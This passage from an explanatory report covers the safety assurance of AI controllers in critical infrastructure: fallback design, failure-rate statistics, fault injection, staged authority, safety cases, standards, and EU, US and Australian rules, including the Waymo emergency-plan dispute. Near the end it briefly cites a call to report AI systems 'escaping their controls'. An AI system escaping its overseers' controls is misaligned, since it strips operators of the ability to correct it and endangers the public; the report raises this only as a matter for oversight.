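| Power-grid balancing | Frequency drifts and equipment disconnects | Seconds | Automatic controls that are already running |
| Robotaxi in a junction | The car blocks other traffic | None, if an ambulance is behind it | Enough backup control to clear the junction |

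A rough calculation shows how little time a grid has. Suppose a 50-hertz grid suddenly loses 5 percent of its generation, and its spinning machines store enough energy to supply their full output for four seconds. Frequency then falls at

50 × 0.05 / (2 × 4) ≈ 0.31 hertz per second

If nothing responded, grid frequency would fall in about four seconds to 48.8 hertz, the level at which Britain starts to disconnect customers automatically. Holding the AI's last command would not work either, because generation has to change as demand does. A grid controller's fallback must therefore already be running when the AI fails.

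A car's backup system needs enough steering, power and perception to get the car out of a junction before stopping. This makes it more complex and harder to verify than a plain emergency brake.

A stop that is safe for one machine can be harmful when many stop together, as the robotaxis did in San Francisco and the data centres did in Virginia. An operator that designs a fallback for a single site or vehicle also has to work out what happens if every site or vehicle uses it in the same minute.

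## Testing, standards and law

The operators of a waterworks with a command limit, a backup controller and an independent shutdown system may still not know how often its AI will send a dangerous command. If such failures are rare, measuring their rate by running the AI and counting them takes far longer than most people expect.

### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a controller fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without such a failure is e^(−λn), which drops to 5 percent when

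λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a system runs for n hours without failing, the 95 percent upper bound on its hourly failure rate is 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a failure-free record of that length would have been less than 5 percent likely. The safety engineer Peter Ladkin (2013) confirms in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* that the same rule applies to software. For example, 300,000 failure-free hours give 95 percent confidence in a rate of no more than one failure per 100,000 hours.

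The IEC 61508 standard sets safety integrity levels (SILs). *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) defines a SIL as a target probability of dangerous failure for a particular safety function. The target is per demand for emergency shutdown systems, which rarely have to act, and per hour for equipment that works continuously.

| Level | Dangerous failures allowed | Clean record needed | Time at one plant |
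|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million hours | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours | 34,000 years |

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, put the requirement for SIL 1 at 3 million hours, which corresponds to the strict end of that level. They add that such records are hard to accumulate in practice.

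A single failure in n hours raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so a plant aiming for SIL 1 would need 54 years of operation. With two failures, it would need 72 years. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, likewise found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a reliability claim.

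The problem is most extreme in aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

Shutdown systems are much easier to test because engineers can create the demands artificially. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites a target of one failure in 10,000 demands for the reactor protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. By the same reasoning as above, showing with 99 percent confidence that the system meets this target takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, or less than 11 months at one test every ten minutes.

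### Pooling plants and carrying records forward

Thirty-five plants with the same AI controller could together collect 300,000 hours in a year. But Braband and Schäbe point out that hours can be combined this way only if the copies are similar and work in similar environments. Suppose 30 of the plants draw clean water from reservoirs and five use a muddy river. A failure-free record at the reservoir plants is little evidence of how the AI handles muddy water. The river plants contribute only about 44,000 hours a year, enough to show that the AI fails there no more than once in about 15,000 hours.

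Updates also shorten the record. If the vendor retrains the model every three months, the 35 plants collect about 77,000 hours on each version, which supports a claim of one failure in 26,000 hours. Supporting a claim of one failure in 100,000 hours would take 137 plants. If the vendor updates the model because it failed, the old record applies only to the version that was replaced.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a way to give a system's old safety record partial credit when its operating conditions change, since discarding the record completely seems wasteful. In the paper's example, a driverless car has driven in a city all winter without failures and is about to drive there in summer. An assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under cautious assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter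 scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones.

With 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor's confidence that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000 rises from 84 to 90 percent as the winter record grows from nothing to 1,000 scenarios, but a longer winter record would add little. These figures assume that the car's software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for later work. Retraining could well justify discounting the earlier record more steeply, since it can change the model's behaviour in conditions it used to handle well.

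The quality of the logs matters as much as their length. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2016) lists detailed operating logs and the absence of masked failures among the requirements for a statistical claim. If the AI requests 15 milligrams of chlorine per litre and the command limit cuts the dose to 2.5, the water stays safe and the plant's records may show no failure. An estimate of the AI's own failure rate must still count that request as a failure.

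*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record each failure but not its type. Its example is a monitor that can override a driverless car's planned move. Unnecessary braking and a missed hazard both count as errors, though the second is usually far worse. Salako and Muhammad found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

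### Injected faults

Engineers can speed up testing by creating faults in a simulator. For the waterworks, they would freeze the chlorine sensor at its last value, make it drift, report the flow in the wrong unit, cut the network or jam a valve. In each run, they would record whether the AI sends a dangerous command and whether the next layer stops it.

To turn the results into a failure rate, they need to know how often each fault happens in reality:

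failure rate = sum over all faults of (how often the fault occurs × chance that the AI then fails)

If the sensor freezes twice a year and the AI mishandles 1 percent of freezes, this fault causes an average of one failure every 50 years. By the 3/n rule, showing that the AI mishandles no more than 1 percent of freezes takes about 300 simulated freezes without a failure. The estimate leaves out faults that nobody thought of, so the true failure rate could be higher. The simulator also has to reproduce how the real plant behaves during a fault, and engineers have the least data for checking it under those conditions.

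A different kind of test uses a representative sample. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a detector for German stop signs that is allowed to miss at most 0.2 percent of them. With 100,000 test images, the detector must miss fewer than 149 signs to show with 99.99 percent confidence that it meets the target. If it missed 200, exactly 0.2 percent, it could have met the target in the test by luck. The calculation holds only if the test images resemble what the detector will encounter on German streets.

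A utility needs to test with both random samples, which contain few rare events, and injected faults, which are deliberately unrepresentative. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) similarly recommends adding edge cases to representative inputs. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) connects safety levels to tests on data unlike the training data. The storm forecasts described earlier went wrong on this kind of data.

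### Shadow operation and staged authority

In shadow operation, the AI receives live data from the plant and chooses commands, but the existing controller still runs the plant. Engineers log the AI's choices and investigate where they differ from the commands actually carried out. This exposes the AI to real sensors, missing readings and unusual conditions at no risk to customers.

Shadow mode cannot test how the AI handles the results of its own decisions, because those decisions are never carried out. If the AI would let the hilltop tank run low until electricity gets cheap, the old rules still keep refilling it, so the AI is never tested with a nearly empty tank. When the AI and the old rules disagree, the outcome may not show which was right. Salako and Muhammad note that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not prove that braking was necessary. Assessors then have to reconstruct what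 would have happened otherwise, usually in a simulator.

Giving the AI authority in stages fills part of this gap. It might begin by recommending doses, then set them within a narrow range while staff are present, then at night, then within a wider range. The Chinese data centre described earlier took this approach when it extended the AI's control from four cooling units to all of them.

A simple formula suggests how large each step can be. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, then after n hours without failure

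chance of another m hours without failure = n / (n + m)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the AI has a 91 percent chance of getting through the next 100 hours but only a 50 percent chance of getting through the next 1,000. Short extensions with a review after each therefore make sense even when the record is too short to support a long-term claim. Salako and Muhammad describe research on driverless cars that uses the same idea with more cautious statistics. The formula behind these figures assumes that conditions stay the same, but widening the range of permitted doses changes them, so engineers should begin each stage with less confidence than the formula gives.

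### Safety cases

None of these tests is enough alone. A safety case combines their results in a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions, with evidence for each step.

The chlorine example shows why this can succeed where a long test run fails. Suppose the waterworks wants no more than one dangerous dose in 10,000 years. Showing that directly would take 30,000 years. But the plant has several layers, and the safety case can make a modest claim about each:

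| Claim | Evidence at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| The AI sends a dangerous command at most once a year | 3 clean years at one plant, or 1 year at three similar plants |
| The command limit misses at most 1 in 10 | About 30 clean tests |
| The backup controller misses at most 1 in 10 | About 30 clean tests |
| The safety instrumented system misses at most 1 in 100 | About 300 clean tests |

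If the layers fail independently, the failure rates from the earlier example combine to one dangerous dose in 10,000 years. The AI has to meet only a modest target because simpler equipment provides most of the protection.

The argument is also most likely to be wrong where it multiplies the layers' failure probabilities, because this assumes that the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't establish independence at very low failure rates, because failures of several parts together would be too rare to observe. Engineers therefore have to justify independence from the design, for example by showing that the safety system has its own sensor, power supply and valve. If an inspector then finds that two layers share a sensor, the claim of independence can fail even though the test results are still valid.

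A safety case can also become a defence of a decision already made. Assurance 2.0, an approach to building safety cases, therefore requires assessors to record and answer "defeaters", which are specific reasons the argument might be wrong. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should address. Braband and Schäbe observe that its 2019 draft described what to argue but not how, and that the draft's preface said conformance did not guarantee safety.

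### What the standards say about AI

IEC 61508 is poorly suited to machine learning. Ordinary software fails because of design mistakes, which the standard addresses mainly by controlling how developers specify, write and check the software. But a trained model can give wrong answers for some inputs even when its code works as intended.

The standard's table of software methods marks AI for fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. Braband and Schäbe read this as a warning against systems that change themselves unpredictably after a fault, and think AI built into the controller from the start is a different case. They propose reserving part of the permitted dangerous failures for the model's statistical errors. That would at least include the model's error rate in the calculation, though an assessor would still have to estimate it. The standard offers limited help with that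 estimate. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) describe its annex on statistical evaluation of software as sparse and sometimes misleading.

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, addressed the gap in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024. It sorts AI by its role, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no influence on one. It also sorts the technology into three classes:

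- AI that developers can assess with existing safety standards.
- AI that needs additional methods to make up for what those standards can't check.
- AI for which no known methods are sufficient.

Under this approach, an AI that chooses chlorine doses behind an independent shutdown needs less evidence than an AI that decides when to shut down. The document only gives guidance. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements but was still a draft in 2025. Carmakers have a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts existing vehicle safety standards to AI.

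### Duties in the European Union

Companies have to follow standards only when a law, regulator or contract requires it. The EU's AI Act is the broadest attempt to make standards binding for infrastructure. As adopted in 2024, it classifies AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

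The Act's preamble gives a system that monitors water pressure as an example of a safety component. A tool that predicts next week's water demand probably isn't one. AI that doses chlorine is harder to classify, because the preamble describes safety components as protecting infrastructure without being needed for it to function, while the legal definition also includes components whose failure endangers people.

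The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Operators must monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. Developers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it. The Act sets no maximum failure rate. Developers of infrastructure systems check their own compliance without an outside assessor.

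These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. The original Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A controller that a utility buys in 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting the duties.

### Duties in the United States and Australia

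The United States has no equivalent law for AI in infrastructure. The December 2025 guidance on safeguards is voluntary, as is NIST's framework for managing AI risks. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers of the most powerful models to give the government early access but rules out mandatory licensing under that scheme. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require the government to review such models before release. The review would cover their potential for cyberattacks and weapons, so it would not test whether a pump controller works.

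Some sectors have binding rules, and most of these apply whether or not an operator uses AI. Grid companies must follow NERC's reliability standards, and federal regulators are considering ride-through rules for data centres. Water suppliers must keep the annual average chlorine level in their pipes at or below 4 milligrams per litre. Rules like these set a result and leave the method open, so regulators do not need to understand the AI. But a two-hour overdose would barely change an annual average, so a result-based rule protects people only against the failures that regulators anticipated when they wrote it.

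Australia comes closer to a general duty. According to CISC's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025), the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires the owners and operators it covers to keep and follow a risk management programme. CISC, the government's infrastructure security centre, says they have broad discretion over how they manage hazards and only encourages them to use AI-specific frameworks. It advises operators to avoid relying on AI output for critical systems and to have a person oversee any decision that AI informs.

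Operators in Australia must also report cyber security incidents with a relevant or significant impact, including those that involve AI. If an AI at a water treatment plant adds too much chlorine because a sensor drifted, the operator might not have to report it under this rule, since nobody has breached the plant's security.

### Emergency plans for driverless fleets

California requires driverless car companies to hold permits and to report stoppages to the state's Public Utilities Commission. After the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, the commission had to consider whether to add to these requirements.

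On 30 January 2026, two weeks before the city filed its request, Waymo told the commission that it saw no safety or reliability issue from the blackout that the commission's rulemaking should address. It said its cars had handled the vast majority of situations, and listed its fixes for dark traffic signals. It also pointed to its incident managers, who work around the clock with support from more than 100 specialists.

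On 13 February, SFMTA asked the commission to work with the Department of Motor Vehicles to make every driverless car company write an emergency plan for its own fleet. The companies would have to:

- match each plan to the size of the fleet and its past performance in emergencies
- consult the affected public agencies on drafts
- give local authorities the number, length and location of stoppages on request
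- test the plans in joint exercises, on the road if requested
- update them as fleets or service areas grow.

The city argued that harm grows with the number of cars and that an earthquake would be much worse than the blackout. Stalled Waymo cars had blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, one causing a 41-minute delay. The city also said that companies cooperate best while waiting for a permit decision, which is a reason to make cooperation a condition of the permit.

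The stalls in the Fourth of July crowds count against Waymo's view because its fixes for blackouts did not prevent them. But Waymo agreed to pause service before November's storm, which suggests that voluntary cooperation can work when there is time to ask for it. The case for mandatory exercises is stronger than for any particular technical fix, because an exercise could reveal an overloaded hotline before an ambulance depends on it.

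Waymo has a weaker case in the dispute over data. The company voluntarily disclosed its total for the blackout but keeps detailed stoppage reports confidential. City planners can't check whether cars tend to stall near fire stations without knowing where they stalled.

### Should the rules be binding?

In their paper of 3 December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues recommend that businesses and governments at every level act soon to manage AI in infrastructure, using established practices for reducing the risks of new technology. They compare AI with the internet connections that utilities began adding in the 1990s, which have left them struggling with cyber threats ever since. They expect changes to be difficult and very expensive once AI is embedded in essential systems, whereas today's heavy investment in AI can cover the cost of resilience.

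Timing is a good reason to set rules early, but a better reason to make them mandatory is that some of the harm from operators' failures falls on others. For example, a data centre that disconnects to protect its servers leaves the grid with surplus power. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want a new expert agency to enforce safety testing and transparency for AI generally. They warn that relying on laws written for other purposes adds to a growing number of temporary fixes.

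Opponents of detailed rules worry that the rules will quickly become outdated. SC Media's commentary on cyber defence, *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, favours flexible thresholds based on outcomes over rigid checklists. Rules can also delay repairs. If every update had required full retesting, Waymo would have taken longer to fix the fault that let a car drive on after a police officer had stopped it. A small waterworks with two technicians may also give up on a useful tool because it cannot handle the paperwork, or complete the paperwork without doing the checks.

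These objections count heavily against a law that specifies how to test each AI model, especially while the standards are unfinished. They are weaker against a law that requires an independent shutdown system where a failure could poison people, because engineers already know how to build and test one.

Buyers can impose some duties on vendors without waiting for a law. Most British infrastructure operators buy AI instead of building it, so techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* treats the purchase as a chance to demand evidence. A contract could require the vendor to announce updates, supply test results and let the utility refuse a new version until it has run alongside the existing system without controlling anything. But a small town has little bargaining power over a large vendor, and techUK represents technology companies, so it has a commercial interest in approaches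 its members find acceptable. Separately, RAND is working with the UK government's AI Security Institute on ways to monitor how AI affects infrastructure.

A legal duty to report failures would probably add more for its cost than other legal duties. No single waterworks can collect 300,000 hours of data, and vendors have little reason to publish their failures. In *النظام المالي الأمريكي لا يواكب الذكاء الاصطناعي*, published in the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan, former US Treasury secretary Hank Paulson calls for AI developers and infrastructure operators to be required to report the first signs of security breaches, dangerous model behaviour or systems escaping their controls. techUK would add AI to existing incident-reporting schemes, which would spare operators a second set of forms.

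Congress is considering the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, but give it no power to regulate, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board could give a more reliable account of causes than competing company statements, but it might not be able to investigate an accident such as a chemical overdose at a waterworks.

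To support the statistics, a regulator would need reports not just of accidents but also of each controller's software version, its operating hours and conditions, and the dangerous commands that a safeguard blocked.
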